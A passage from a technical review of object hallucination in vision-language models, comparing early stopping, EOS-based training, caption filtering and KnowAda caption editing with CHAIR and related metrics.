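LLaVA-1.5's hallucination scores barely changed after the same extra training with the ordinary loss, so the improvement came from the changed loss. MiniGPT-v2 improved without losing recall. The original LLaVA improved mainly by naming fewer objects, since its recall fell by almost eight points and the share of those objects that were wrong hardly changed.

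After training on LLaVA-Instruct, LLaVA-1.5 dropped wrong objects from its captions much more often than correct ones. It left out 367 objects that it had mentioned before, and 72% of them were absent from the photos, whereas absent objects had made up only about 27% of the different objects it originally named. The averages in the paper imply that the new captions also introduced nearly 90 wrong objects, so they were not just the old captions with the end cut off.

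The method's formula has a weakness. Captions that end at a given point raise the EOS probability there, but captions that continue from the same point no longer lower it. Fully minimizing the loss would make the model stop wherever any comparable caption had stopped, even if it could see more. In practice, the average EOS probability rose and then levelled off during the single pass through Detail23K.

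The bias towards short captions is clearer in models that used the new loss for all three passes of their instruction training. LLaVA's caption-level CHAIR fell from 35.4% to 24.2%, but its recall also fell, from 64.8% to 55.9%. Giving the old and new losses equal weight resulted in a CHAIR of 26.6% and a recall of 57.5%.

### Filtering captions by their effect on stopping

The other remedy keeps the ordinary loss and removes some of the training data. Yue and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 to score each example in LLaVA-Instruct. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to EOS at position $i$, the scores are

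$$S_{\text{pos}} = -\sum_{i:\ \text{text ends}} \log p_i \qquad S_{\text{neg}} = -\sum_{i:\ \text{text continues}} \log(1 - p_i)$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is high when the text ends where the model would have continued, so training on it should encourage stopping. $S_{\text{neg}}$ is high when the text continues where the model would have stopped. The overall harm score is $S_{\text{neg}} - S_{\text{pos}}$.

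Suppose the model gives EOS probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 after the five sentences of a caption, and almost zero elsewhere. Then $S_{\text{neg}}$ is 1.21, $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 0.51 and the harm score is 0.70. If the caption ended after its third sentence, the score would be 0.16 − 1.20 ≈ −1.05, and the caption would count as helpful.

The researchers then trained LLaVA on what was left after removing different parts of the data.

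| Examples removed | Average training length | Words written | Caption-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178.3 | 57.8 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Most harmful 10% | 171.7 | 63.7 | 35.4% | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| Most harmful 20% | 168.2 | 45.5 | 27.0% | 10.6% | 58.9% |
| Most harmful 30% | 166.7 | 49.2 | 29.4% | 11.7% | 58.0% |
| Random 20% | 178.2 | 68.9 | 35.5% | 11.8% | 61.9% |
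| Most helpful 20% | 176.8 | 100.6 | 46.6% | 18.9% | 68.6% |

Caption length depended on where the training text ended relative to the points at which a model was likely to stop. Removing the most helpful fifth of the training data shortened the average text by 1% but made the model's captions 74% longer. Removing the most harmful fifth shortened the average text by 6% and the captions by 21%. If the models had simply copied the average length of their training text, they would all have written captions of similar length.

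The result is also some evidence against the view that false details are the main cause, because the score doesn't depend on whether a caption is true. Sun and colleagues' hallucination filter had barely changed their scores, but they didn't measure CHAIR, so their tests could have missed an improvement in long captions.

The filter doesn't distinguish the stopping account from the perception-gap argument. Captions that continue past a model's natural stopping point probably contain more details the model can't see, so removing those captions changes both what the model learns to say and when it learns to stop. Separating the two effects requires editing details within captions and comparing the results with a control that removes details at random. Yanuka and colleagues later did this with KnowAda.

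The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because Yue and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Removing a random fifth of the data lengthened the captions by 11 words, a change almost as large as the 12-word reduction from removing the most harmful fifth. Removing the most harmful tenth brought no benefit. The jump to 100.6 words is harder to attribute to chance.

Even that jump may have another cause. LLaVA-Instruct includes conversations with several answers, each ending in an EOS token. Since $S_{\text{pos}}$ sums over all of these endings, the most helpful fifth may have contained many conversations with short answers. Removing them would leave a larger share of long descriptions for the model to imitate.

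### Comparison with cutting captions short

Hallucinated objects are more common towards the end of a caption, as *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) also found. Deleting the last sentences should therefore reduce CHAIR without any training. Yue and colleagues shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions in two ways. One kept a fixed percentage of each caption's words, and the other raised the EOS token's score as the caption grew longer.

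Both methods reduced hallucination and recall. At similar recall, though, the models trained with selective EOS supervision had a smaller share of absent objects among those they named. So the training did better than simple truncation, at least on object-level CHAIR, the only hallucination score in this comparison.

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, tested a less crude cut on the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. He added a constant $b$ to the EOS logit at every step. When the model always writes its most likely token, the result is the original caption cut at the first step $t$ where

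$$\log p_t(\text{EOS}) + b \;\geq\; \max_{v \neq \text{EOS}} \log p_t(v)$$

The caption ends at the first point where EOS comes close enough to being the most likely token. That point depends on the model's own stopping signal, so it can vary from image to image.

| Method | Caption-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR | Recall | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective EOS supervision on LLaVA-Instruct | 50.0% → 36.8% | 15.4% → 11.3% | 77.1% → 74.3% | 100.6 → 76.2 |
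| Constant added to the EOS logit, no training | 47.2% → 34.6% | 14.4% → 10.6% | 80.5% → 76.4% | 89.7 → 66.5 |

The starting scores differ, so the comparison is rough. Selective EOS supervision lost a little less recall, but changing one number in the model, with no further training, reduced hallucination nearly as much. This supports the claim that LLaVA-1.5 has a useful stopping signal. It also suggests that the training mostly made the model act on that signal sooner, without improving its vision or its choice of words.

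Part of the apparent benefit of stopping early comes from errors in CHAIR. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, inspected the objects that CHAIR flagged in 500 LLaVA-1.5 captions and judged over 55% of the flags unjustified. If a caption mentions seats for passengers, CHAIR counts a passenger, and it can count a car when the caption says there are no cars. The human captions used for checking also omit small objects, such as a laptop's keyboard. These errors are more common in detailed captions, so CHAIR exaggerates how much a model improves when it writes less.

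Feng and colleagues also found that models tend to mention smaller objects later in a caption. Small objects are often the hardest to make out, so the perception gap is another possible explanation for why errors gather at the end.

### Errors that stopping can't correct

If a model gets a colour or a count wrong in its first sentence, stopping after the second won't correct it. An example in *Less is More* shows a similar problem with positions. LLaVA-1.5 describes three doughnuts on a table, one in the centre and one on either side. After selective EOS supervision, it describes three doughnuts stacked on top of each other. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong, but CHAIR doesn't score positions.

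Tests with short answers show almost no benefit. Selective EOS supervision raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 score on POPE from 85.9 to 86.0 and lowered its MME perception score from 1,516 to 1,490. On MMHal-Bench, which includes questions about attributes and counts, *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists a hallucination rate of 59% for the EOS method and 61.5% for plain LLaVA-1.5.

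These results limit the stopping account to long descriptions but don't contradict it, because a yes-or-no answer is too short for late stopping to affect. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call late stopping only the simplest of several sources of hallucination.

A model trained with selective EOS supervision may also still guess. It still trains on the words "two benches", even when it can't see any, but becomes more likely to stop before it reaches that part of a description. Forcing it to continue would show whether it starts guessing again, but Yue and colleagues didn't try this.

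### Making a model stop later without detailed captions

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, ran the opposite experiment to get longer captions. They started with three models that had learned to write COCO captions of about ten words. Each model captioned COCO photos, and the researchers trained it only to lower the probability of the EOS token at the end of its own captions. The models had no new captions to copy, so this stage of training could not have taught them unseen or false details.

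| Model | Words | Object-level CHAIR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with OPT | 11.6 → 34.3 | 2.5% → 6.2% | 48.6% → 60.8% |
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5 | 10.1 → 43.6 | 2.4% → 7.3% | 43.8% → 60.8% |
| PaliGemma | 10.3 → 23.4 | 3.8% → 4.3% | 54.9% → 57.9% |

Hallucination rose in all three models, which is good evidence that suppressing EOS can cause it even without dense captions. But recall rose too, which means much of the added text was correct. PaliGemma's captions more than doubled in length with only a small increase in errors, although its recall rose the least.

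Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva also tested TinyLLaVA, a model of similar size trained on detailed descriptions. It wrote 53 words on average and scored 6.3% on object-level CHAIR with 62.8% recall, close to the BLIP-2 models that wrote longer captions. If copying unseen details made a large difference beyond adding length, TinyLLaVA should have done clearly worse at this level of recall. But the models differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

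### Length and the number of claims

Captions can become more accurate without becoming shorter. Lee examined versions of LLaVA-1.5 that other researchers had trained to prefer accurate responses. One of them, RLAIF-V, wrote slightly longer captions than the original (93 words instead of 90) but named fewer kinds of object (an average of 2.2 per caption instead of 3.2). Its object-level CHAIR was 3.4%, compared with 14.4% for the original.

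For RLAIF-V and two similar models, Lee measured how much of this improvement the original model could match by stopping early. When he cut the original model's captions until recall was equal, this reproduced 58% to 86% of the reduction in object-level CHAIR on two sets of COCO photos. When he matched the number of words instead, it reproduced at most 22%. So a large part of the improvement came from naming fewer objects, even though the captions stayed long.

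He also lowered the three models' EOS logit to make their captions longer. This recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost recall, and nearly all the objects in the added text had already appeared in the caption, so a longer caption doesn't necessarily contain more guesses.

The same trade-off appears in methods that change word selection without retraining the model. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues tested six such methods in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) and found that lower caption-level CHAIR generally went with lower recall (correlation 0.73). But some improvement can remain after accounting for length. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a retrained version of LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum response length than the original did at 40%, and its coverage stayed comparable.

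### Newer models

Evidence from newer models is mostly correlational. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models on chest X-rays and found that longer responses contained hallucinations more often. For Gemini 3 Flash, a randomly chosen response with a hallucination had about a 90% chance of being longer than one without. The prompts varied, though, and those that call for long answers may also be harder.

*CLOSE* (2026) gives counts for 500 images, based on the official CHAIR program.

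| Model | Words per caption | Objects flagged as absent |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 92 | 431 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 156 | 214 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 318 | 440 |

One of the two Qwen models wrote twice as many words as the other and had about twice as many flagged objects. But Qwen3-VL wrote more than three times as much as LLaVA-1.5 and had almost the same number of flags, many of them false alarms, including 80 cases where CHAIR mistook the colour orange for the fruit. The length at which a model starts to guess therefore differs greatly between models, and limiting all training captions to a length that suits LLaVA-1.5 would hold back a model that can see more.

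## The view that rich descriptions help and the fault lies elsewhere

Developers who trained models on richer captions have mostly got better models, whereas we would expect worse ones if dense captions taught models to make things up. Some researchers therefore think the fault lies in how models use the image, not in the captions. They argue that models take in far more of the image than their answers suggest, or that models rely too much on the words already written.

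### What richer captions did for the models

Chen and colleagues tested their GPT-4 Vision captions by substituting them for an equal number of detailed captions in other models' fine-tuning data, keeping the image sources as similar as they could. This changed 14.5% of the data for LLaVA and 3.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat. Scores on MME rose by 222.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, 22.0 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and 22.3 for Qwen-VL-Chat. On MMBench, the gains were 2.7, 1.3 and 1.5 points.

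The swap replaced one kind of dense caption with another. The new captions were longer, but the model that wrote them had also seen the images, so the trained models may have benefited from fewer false details rather than more detail. Another experiment compared short and long captions for the same 558,000 images in a training stage before fine-tuning. BLIP wrote the short captions, and the captioner that Chen and colleagues had trained on GPT-4 Vision's output wrote the long ones.

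| Captions | MME perception | MMBench | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1516.9 | 65.3 | 66.8 |
| Short | 1521.6 | 66.2 | 66.9 |
| Long | 1539.8 | 68.3 | 68.9 |

SEED is a set of about 14,000 questions about images. The long captions helped on all three tests, even though Saito and colleagues later found errors in more than a quarter of the sentences this captioner wrote about their test photos. A model can evidently benefit from long captions that are partly wrong.

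Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, report the largest test with human descriptions. Annotators described each image aloud for at least 60 or 90 seconds, and a text-only language model turned the transcripts into captions averaging 196 words. The researchers trained a model, Molmo, on these captions and then on questions and answers, and scored its captions with F1.

| Captions in training | Caption F1 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
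|---|---|---|
| None from PixMo | – | 74.9 |
| PixMo, 89,000 images | 49.6 | 75.5 |
| PixMo, 178,000 images | 51.6 | 76.3 |
| PixMo, 356,000 images | 52.6 | 76.2 |
| PixMo, 712,000 images | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o captions for the PixMo images | 52.9 | 77.5 |
| ShareGPT captions, 158,000 images | 36.3 | 74.9 |

Training Molmo on more of PixMo's captions improved its descriptions and slightly raised its benchmark scores. Human judges preferred the standard Molmo to a version trained without the captions in 65% of cases, excluding ties. GPT-4o's captions worked about as well as the human ones, so the benefit doesn't depend on people writing the text.

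### Whether these tests measured hallucination

The 11 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used measure general ability and don't include CHAIR or POPE, which test for object hallucination. Most consist of direct questions. A model could learn to answer more of these correctly and still mention a bench that isn't there when it writes a long description of a park.

Molmo's caption score comes closer, because precision falls when a caption contains errors. But F1 can rise while precision falls, so the F1 scores in the table can't rule out a drop in precision. For example, if richer captions moved a model from 70% precision and 40% recall to 65% and 46%, its F1 would rise from 50.9 to 53.9 even though a larger share of its statements would be wrong.

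Molmo also sees much more detail than LLaVA. It receives a small version of the whole image and typically 12 enlarged crops, which the encoder processes separately. When Deitke and colleagues removed the crops, caption F1 fell from 54.1 to 46.7 and the benchmark average from 76.9 to 62.8. If a caption mentions three distant limousines, Molmo may therefore be able to see them when LLaVA can't. Molmo's success shows that dense captions suit a model that can see fine detail, which the perception-gap argument also predicts.

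The training also reduced the problem of deciding when to end a caption. In 90% of examples, the prompt included a hint about the caption's length, so the model didn't have to infer it from the image alone. Adding the hints raised caption F1 from 53.0 to 54.1.

A newer comparison, *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), does measure hallucination. It used an image generator to alter COCO photos so that the right answer to a yes-or-no question changed. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both the original and the altered image, so a model that guesses from the setting and gives the same answer twice gets no credit. Some edits exploit objects that often appear together, and others test whether a model confuses things that look alike.

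The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 got 34.9% of the first kind of pair right, and its successor LLaVA-1.6 got 61.0%. The score on look-alikes rose from 47.7% to 71.8%. He and colleagues also asked 100 questions that couldn't be answered from the image, such as the name of a car's owner, and had language models rate from 0 to 100 how much uncertainty each answer expressed. That score rose from 11.8 to 56.7.

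LLaVA-1.6 had both higher-resolution input and better instruction data, so we can't attribute the improvement to either one alone. A smaller increase in resolution within LLaVA-1.5 had added only 1.2 and 3.1 points on the two kinds of pair and had slightly lowered the uncertainty score. This hints that the better data caused much of the improvement, but instruction data contains more than captions, and LLaVA-1.6's increase in resolution was larger. None of these comparisons changed only the richness of the captions and counted errors in long descriptions.

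### What the encoder records

A model may fail to make out a detail because the encoder never recorded it, or because the language model didn't use what the encoder recorded. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2024) similarly distinguishes an encoder that misses details from a connector that fails to match good visual features with words. A sharper encoder helps only when the detail was never recorded.

Earlier work had blamed the encoder. Researchers gave CLIP an image and several captions, only one of which was free of hallucinated objects, and CLIP chose the right one only 10% to 20% of the time. CLIP makes this choice by turning the image and each caption into vectors and picking the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, suspected that the problem lay in comparing whole sentences. They kept the image vector and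 changed only the text side, averaging the score of the full caption $s$ with the scores of its nouns $n_1, \dots, n_N$:

$$F(s) = \frac{C(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} C(n_i)}{N+1}$$

Here $C$ is CLIP's ordinary similarity score. If a caption for a street scene mentions a car and a chair that aren't there, "car" and "chair" are scored separately, and their low scores pull down the average. This method raised accuracy on COCO images from 22.6% to 62.2% without any training. The image vector hadn't changed, so it must already have held much of the information needed to reject the absent objects.

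This is good evidence that the earlier test underrated the encoder, but weaker evidence that the encoder captures everything a dense caption requires. The test checks whether objects are present and doesn't cover counting them or reading signs, and CLIP reached at least 84% after training on the task. Oh and Hwang also used their score to filter captions for an early stage of LLaVA's training. Keeping the highest-scoring 70% raised POPE accuracy from 50.6% to 55.5%, but other cut-offs gave between 50.1% and 51.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They didn't test the filter in supervised fine-tuning.

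Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA's parts separately and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They replaced the image with a written list of its objects and asked LLaVA's language model the POPE questions. The 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 85–87% to almost 100%. They concluded that the language model is reliable when it has the right information, which leaves the encoder or the connector at fault.

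But a list of objects makes the task much easier, since the model only has to check whether a word is on it. The language model did less well on attributes and relations. Given these facts in writing, the same model answered only 68% of attribute questions and 63% of relation questions correctly, compared with 65% and 68% when it was given the image. The larger 13-billion-parameter model did much better on both with text than with images.

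The connector didn't seem to lose much information. Jing and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the larger model's image vectors before and after the connector, and accuracy on three sets of labelled images fell by less than two percentage points. CLIP alone matched attributes and relations to images only about 60% of the time. That figure may understate what CLIP encodes, because LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder, scored 91% on one of POPE's object tests, compared with 83% for CLIP's matching.

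### Errors despite the evidence

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to measure how often each kind of failure occurs. They tested LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 6,074 crowded photographs. They asked each model for the colour, material or shape of a named object and listed the possible answers. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they looked inside it for evidence of the right answer.

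Their method, VELens, starts from the vectors that represent patches of the image in each layer of the language model. It applies the model's own output layer to a patch's vector, which ranks all the words in the vocabulary. If the object is a yellow car, the patch's score is the share of competing colour words that rank below "yellow":

$$s = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u \in T^-} \mathbb{1}\left[\operatorname{rank}(u) > \operatorname{rank}(\text{yellow})\right]$$

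$T^-$ is the set of competing words. If yellow ranks above nine of ten other colours, its score is 0.9. A simple classifier combines the scores from all the layers, and a second classifier checks whether the model has located the car. The image patches come before the question in the input, so their vectors can't contain information from the question. In tests, the combined classifiers ranked a correct attribute above an incorrect one about 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen.

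VELens found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because it can make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the true share $\mu$, using images in which they had covered the object with moderate noise:

$$\mu \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{no evidence found} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{no evidence found after adding noise} \mid \text{error})}$$

For LLaVA, the numerator is 15.6%, and the published bound of 77.5% implies a denominator of about 69%. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%. Most errors on these questions therefore seem to come from unused information.

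The bound assumes that VELens fails to find evidence that is truly absent at least as often as it fails to find evidence in the noisy images. This assumption could fail if VELens relies on associations. For example, a patch that looks like a banana might favour the word "yellow" even if the encoder didn't record the colour, and VELens would then count missing information as present.

The researchers also tried to make the models use the visual evidence they had by multiplying the attention to the object's patches by about seven before renormalising. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12% of the others, but it also made just under 5% of the right answers wrong. The higher correction rate for errors with evidence supports their diagnosis, but three-quarters of those errors remained, and the method needs someone to mark where the object is.

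Veikherman and colleagues point out that counts and spatial relations would require a more elaborate method. These details, along with lettering, are the most likely to be too hard for a small model to see. A model may fail on a yellow car in plain view and on three limousines under a distant monorail track for different reasons, so the 84.4% figure shouldn't be applied to dense captions as a whole.

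Deitke and colleagues have indirect evidence from counting. They trained one version of Molmo to point to each object before giving a total and another to state the number directly. The pointing version scored 86.3% on their counting test, and the other scored 80.2%. A version trained to produce points in random places scored only 76.3%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. Both main versions had the same encoder design, which suggests that some wrong counts come from poor use of the image. However, pointing also gave the first version extra training on where objects are.

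### Relying on the words instead of the image

A language model learns from text which things usually occur together, so it can continue a description plausibly without using the image. Researchers call this tendency the language prior. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 images and then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was present. It answered no about 10% of the time, and object detectors usually didn't find the object either. In these cases, the model could apparently detect that the object was absent but had included it in the description anyway.

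They also fed the model its own caption without the image, and the probabilities of many words hardly changed. This proves little on its own, since the test covered a single picture and words such as "of" are easy to predict without an image. The denials are stronger evidence, but they also fit a narrow version of the perception-gap argument, in which a model learns to guess in long captions but not when asked directly.

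*PerturboLLaVA* (2025) attacks the language prior during training. For about 160,000 examples in LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data, GPT-4o looked at the image, question and answer and wrote a passage that sounded plausible but pointed to a wrong answer. Before a question about the colour of a green banana, for instance, the model might read that bananas turn yellow as they ripen. The training loss is

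$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid I,\, x_p,\, x_q,\, x_{<i})$$

where $I$ is the image, $x_p$ the misleading passage, $x_q$ the question and $x_i$ the words of the original answer. The model isn't trained to write the passage. It has to give the right answer in spite of it, which should push it to rely on the image.

The researchers scored long descriptions of 1,000 images by having GPT-4o compare their claims with detailed human descriptions. They measured CHAIR on a separate set of COCO photos.

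| Text added in training | Precision | Recall | Caption-level CHAIR | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 100 |
| Random, with advice to ignore it | 57.1% | 45.6% | 52.4% | 99 |
| Misleading, with advice to ignore it | 59.5% | 46.5% | 36.1% | 89 |
| Misleading, with no advice | 59.7% | 46.1% | 32.3% | 78 |

These results count against blaming the captions alone. The model made fewer errors and its recall rose slightly, even though it was trained on the same answers, including any false or unseen details in them. The model's shorter captions explain only part of the change. When Lee made LLaVA-1.5 stop earlier, he had to cut its captions by 26% to lower caption-level CHAIR by 12.6 points. Here, caption-level CHAIR fell by 18.1 points with captions 11% shorter.

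The random passages complicate the explanation because they produced more than half of the gain in precision, although they had nothing to do with the image and contained no misleading hint to resist. They barely affected CHAIR, so the misleading text does seem to matter for absent objects. The precision score is also flawed, since it treats a claim as false if the human description leaves it out. In one example, it counts a child's pink jacket as a hallucination for this reason.

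The model may also have learned a shortcut. The passages always point away from the right answer, so the model could lower its loss a little by avoiding whatever they suggest. This shortcut wouldn't help it describe a new image without such a passage, so it probably isn't the source of the improvement in captions.

Two other results suggest that changing how a model weighs its inputs can help, even without giving it new visual information. While training Molmo on captions, Deitke and colleagues randomly blanked out parts of the language model's internal signals for the text but not for the image. Caption F1 was 54.1 with this method, 53.7 when they blanked out signals for both text and image, and 53.1 with no blanking. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing the components that promoted hallucination in five already trained models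 reduced false claims about objects by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

The language prior could still come from the captions. Zhai and colleagues argued that a model learns to predict an object from the surrounding words when its encoder can't detect the object. If so, captions with details the encoder can't detect strengthen the prior, and PerturboLLaVA counteracts a bias that the captions helped create. Testing this would require measuring how much a model depends on the image before and after training on such captions.

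### Learning to read or learning to guess

If the encoder records a detail that the language model can't use, the model has the same incentive to guess as if the encoder had missed the detail.

How much training can help depends on the encoder. In the earlier example with two, three or four parked vehicles, a model that learns only how often each number occurs has an average loss of 1.07 on the number word. If the encoder has recorded the count, the model could learn to read it and bring the loss close to zero. Training on the exact number would then improve the model's vision in practice. If the encoder is frozen and hasn't recorded the count, the model can do no better than guess.

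Training the encoder too may turn some details of the second kind into details of the first. When Chen and colleagues trained on long captions, the MMBench score was 66.6 with the encoder frozen and 68.8 when they also trained the second half of its layers. Molmo's training adjusts the whole encoder. Neither approach can restore lettering that vanished when the image was shrunk.

A single caption can teach a model to read one detail from the image and guess another. The model may start by guessing even the details it could read, because learning how often they appear in captions is easier than learning to see them. Neither an increase in how often the model states a count nor a higher average score on general benchmarks shows whether it is reading or guessing.

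Pairs of new images would show it. Suppose two images are alike except that one has three cars and the other has two. The useful quantity is

$$D = P(\text{writes "three"} \mid \text{three cars}) - P(\text{writes "three"} \mid \text{two cars})$$

A model that guesses from the setting writes "three" equally often for both, so its $D$ is zero however often it gives a number. A model that reads the count perfectly has a $D$ of 1. Researchers could train one copy of a model on captions with exact counts and another on the same captions with "several" instead, then prompt both for a number. If the first copy has a higher $D$, it learned to read counts from the image. If $D$ is the same but the first copy gives more unprompted counts in its captions, it learned to guess.

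The test would be most informative if researchers first used a probe to sort the details by whether the encoder had recorded them. Exact counts should raise $D$ mainly for details the encoder had recorded, and add confident guesses for those it hadn't. Removing both kinds of detail from the captions would prevent the guesses, but it would also remove the examples from which the model could have learned to read the recorded details.

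## Whether removing unseen details works better than removing any details

If models hallucinate because their training captions describe details they can't see, removing those details should help more than removing others. Yanuka and colleagues tested this with KnowAda, a method that edits captions to match what a particular model can see. They worked mainly with DOCCI, which suits the test because people wrote its captions and false details are rare. When Onoe and colleagues asked annotators to compare the accuracy of DOCCI and GPT-4V captions for the same photos, 59% of the ratings favoured neither, and more of the rest favoured DOCCI than GPT-4V.

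### How KnowAda edits captions

Gemini 1.5 Flash first turns each caption into about 12 questions that the caption answers. For the photo of the Las Vegas monorail, one of these asks how many limousines are parked underneath the track. The student model then looks at the photo and answers each question ten times, with some randomness. Gemini marks the answers against the caption, and the share of wrong answers is the question's difficulty:

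$$d = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{right answers} + \text{wrong answers}}$$

A question counts as unknown if its difficulty is above a chosen threshold $T$. In the worked example, the model gave the right number of limousines in 4 of 10 attempts, so that question has a difficulty of 0.6. It correctly named the vehicle as a monorail in 6 of 10 attempts, for a difficulty of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, only the limousine question counts as unknown.

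The paper says that raising the threshold to 70% makes both questions unknown, but under its own rule both become known, because neither has a difficulty above 0.7. The rule must be the correct version, since the paper also says that a threshold of 100% leaves the captions unedited. Lower thresholds therefore remove more details from the captions.

In the last step, Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites the caption so that it no longer answers the unknown questions, while keeping as much of the wording as possible. In the monorail caption, "three limousines" becomes "vehicles" and the Sahara hotel becomes "a hotel" with text on its side. KnowAda often replaces a detail with a vaguer statement that is still true, which is the kind of hedging the perception-gap argument supports.

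For most experiments, Yanuka and colleagues set the threshold at 20%, so a question counted as unknown if the model got three of ten answers wrong. At that setting, even "monorail" would be removed, although the model usually answered correctly. LLaVA-1.5 7B had an average of 6.3 unknown questions per caption, about half of the total, and the editing shortened its training captions from 122 to 81 words. The team also adapted the captions for two smaller models, PaliGemma and TinyLLaVA. About half of the unknown questions were the same for all three models.

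This test of what a model can see is imperfect. A question about the colour of a fire sprinkler reveals that there is a sprinkler, which the model might not have detected without the question. A model that always guesses "two" will be right whenever the correct count is two, even if it can't see the objects. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the encoder missed the detail or the language model failed to use it.

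### Checking captions against a human description

To score the trained models, Yanuka and colleagues developed a measure called DNLI, for decomposed natural language inference. Gemini splits a model's caption into separate statements and compares each with the human description of the photo. A statement is supported if the description implies it, contradicted if the description conflicts with it, and neutral otherwise. For example, if the description mentions one duck and the model writes that there are at least four, the number is contradicted. The two most useful scores are

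$$\text{contradicted share} = \frac{\text{contradicted statements}}{\text{all statements in the model's caption}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{supported statements}}{\text{all statements in the human description}}$$

The paper's printed formula for the first score, contradiction precision, divides by the number of statements in the human description, but its written explanation uses the number of statements the model made. The human ratings show that the written explanation is right, because the contradicted and supported shares add up to exactly 100% in nearly every row, as they should if both are shares of the model's statements.

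Three annotators judged each statement against the photo itself, and the majority decided. They rated about 175 statements per model, from 20 photos. Their labels agreed fairly well with Gemini's on human-written captions (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample is small, so differences of a few points in the human ratings could be due to chance.

### What the edited captions did

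Yanuka and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on two sets of captions for the DOCCI photos, the original human-written set and one written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each cell in this table gives the result with the full captions, then the result with the KnowAda versions.

| Model | Who wrote the captions | Contradicted (automatic) | Contradicted (human raters) | Coverage (automatic) | Words written |
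|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | People | 47.2% → 33.7% | 33.4% → 17.1% | 33.7% → 25.8% | 109 → 55 |
| TinyLLaVA | People | 53.0% → 42.6% | 51.8% → 34.5% | 22.4% → 19.1% | 100 → 53 |
| PaliGemma | People | 41.6% → 38.3% | 20.4% → 18.3% | 24.6% → 28.7% | 62 → 65 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Gemini | 39.1% → 31.0% | 19.3% → 15.8% | 39.7% → 34.5% | 79 → 54 |
| TinyLLaVA | Gemini | 38.1% → 22.9% | 52.1% → 34.0% | 26.3% → 25.4% | 71 → 51 |
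| PaliGemma | Gemini | 38.9% → 32.4% | 19.0% → 18.4% | 39.2% → 36.4% | 72 → 54 |

The share of contradicted statements fell in every case. For LLaVA trained on human captions, the automatic scores imply that contradicted statements per caption fell by 58% and supported ones by 23%. In one example, LLaVA trained on the full captions described a statue of a seated woman in a golden dress, then said she had the head of a weeping, bearded man. After training on the edited captions, it wrote that the statue showed a woman and a man on a stone pedestal.

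But LLaVA's captions also became half as long, and longer captions usually contain more errors. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) found about ten times as much object hallucination in InstructBLIP's long captions as in its short ones. Contradictions also became more frequent towards the end of a caption in the KnowAda experiments. In Lee's early-stopping test, the share of absent objects was about 26% lower in captions that were 26% shorter. KnowAda cut the length of LLaVA's captions by 50% and their contradicted share by 29%. The two measures differ, but shorter captions could plausibly account for much of the improvement.

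PaliGemma trained on human captions is the one case where length didn't fall. Its contradicted share dropped by only 3.3 points, compared with 13.5 for LLaVA. This suggests that editing the captions has some benefit apart from length, but a much smaller one. PaliGemma's coverage rose on the automatic measure, but human raters found that it fell from 43.2% to 38.9%.

The results for Gemini's captions are harder to interpret because KnowAda can also remove false details. Suppose a caption mentions a red ball that isn't in the photo. Gemini checks answers against the caption, so it marks a model wrong for correctly answering that there is no ball. KnowAda then treats the ball as unknown and deletes it. The human captions are therefore the better test of whether true details can cause harm.

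### Removing details at random

Yanuka and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLaVA and the human captions, but removed random details instead of the ones LLaVA had failed on. This is the most important comparison in the paper because it tests whether it matters which details are removed.

| Training captions | Contradicted | Supported | Coverage | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full human captions | 47.2% | 39.4% | 33.7% | 109 |
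| Random details removed | 34.7% | 57.9% | 23.9% | 55 |
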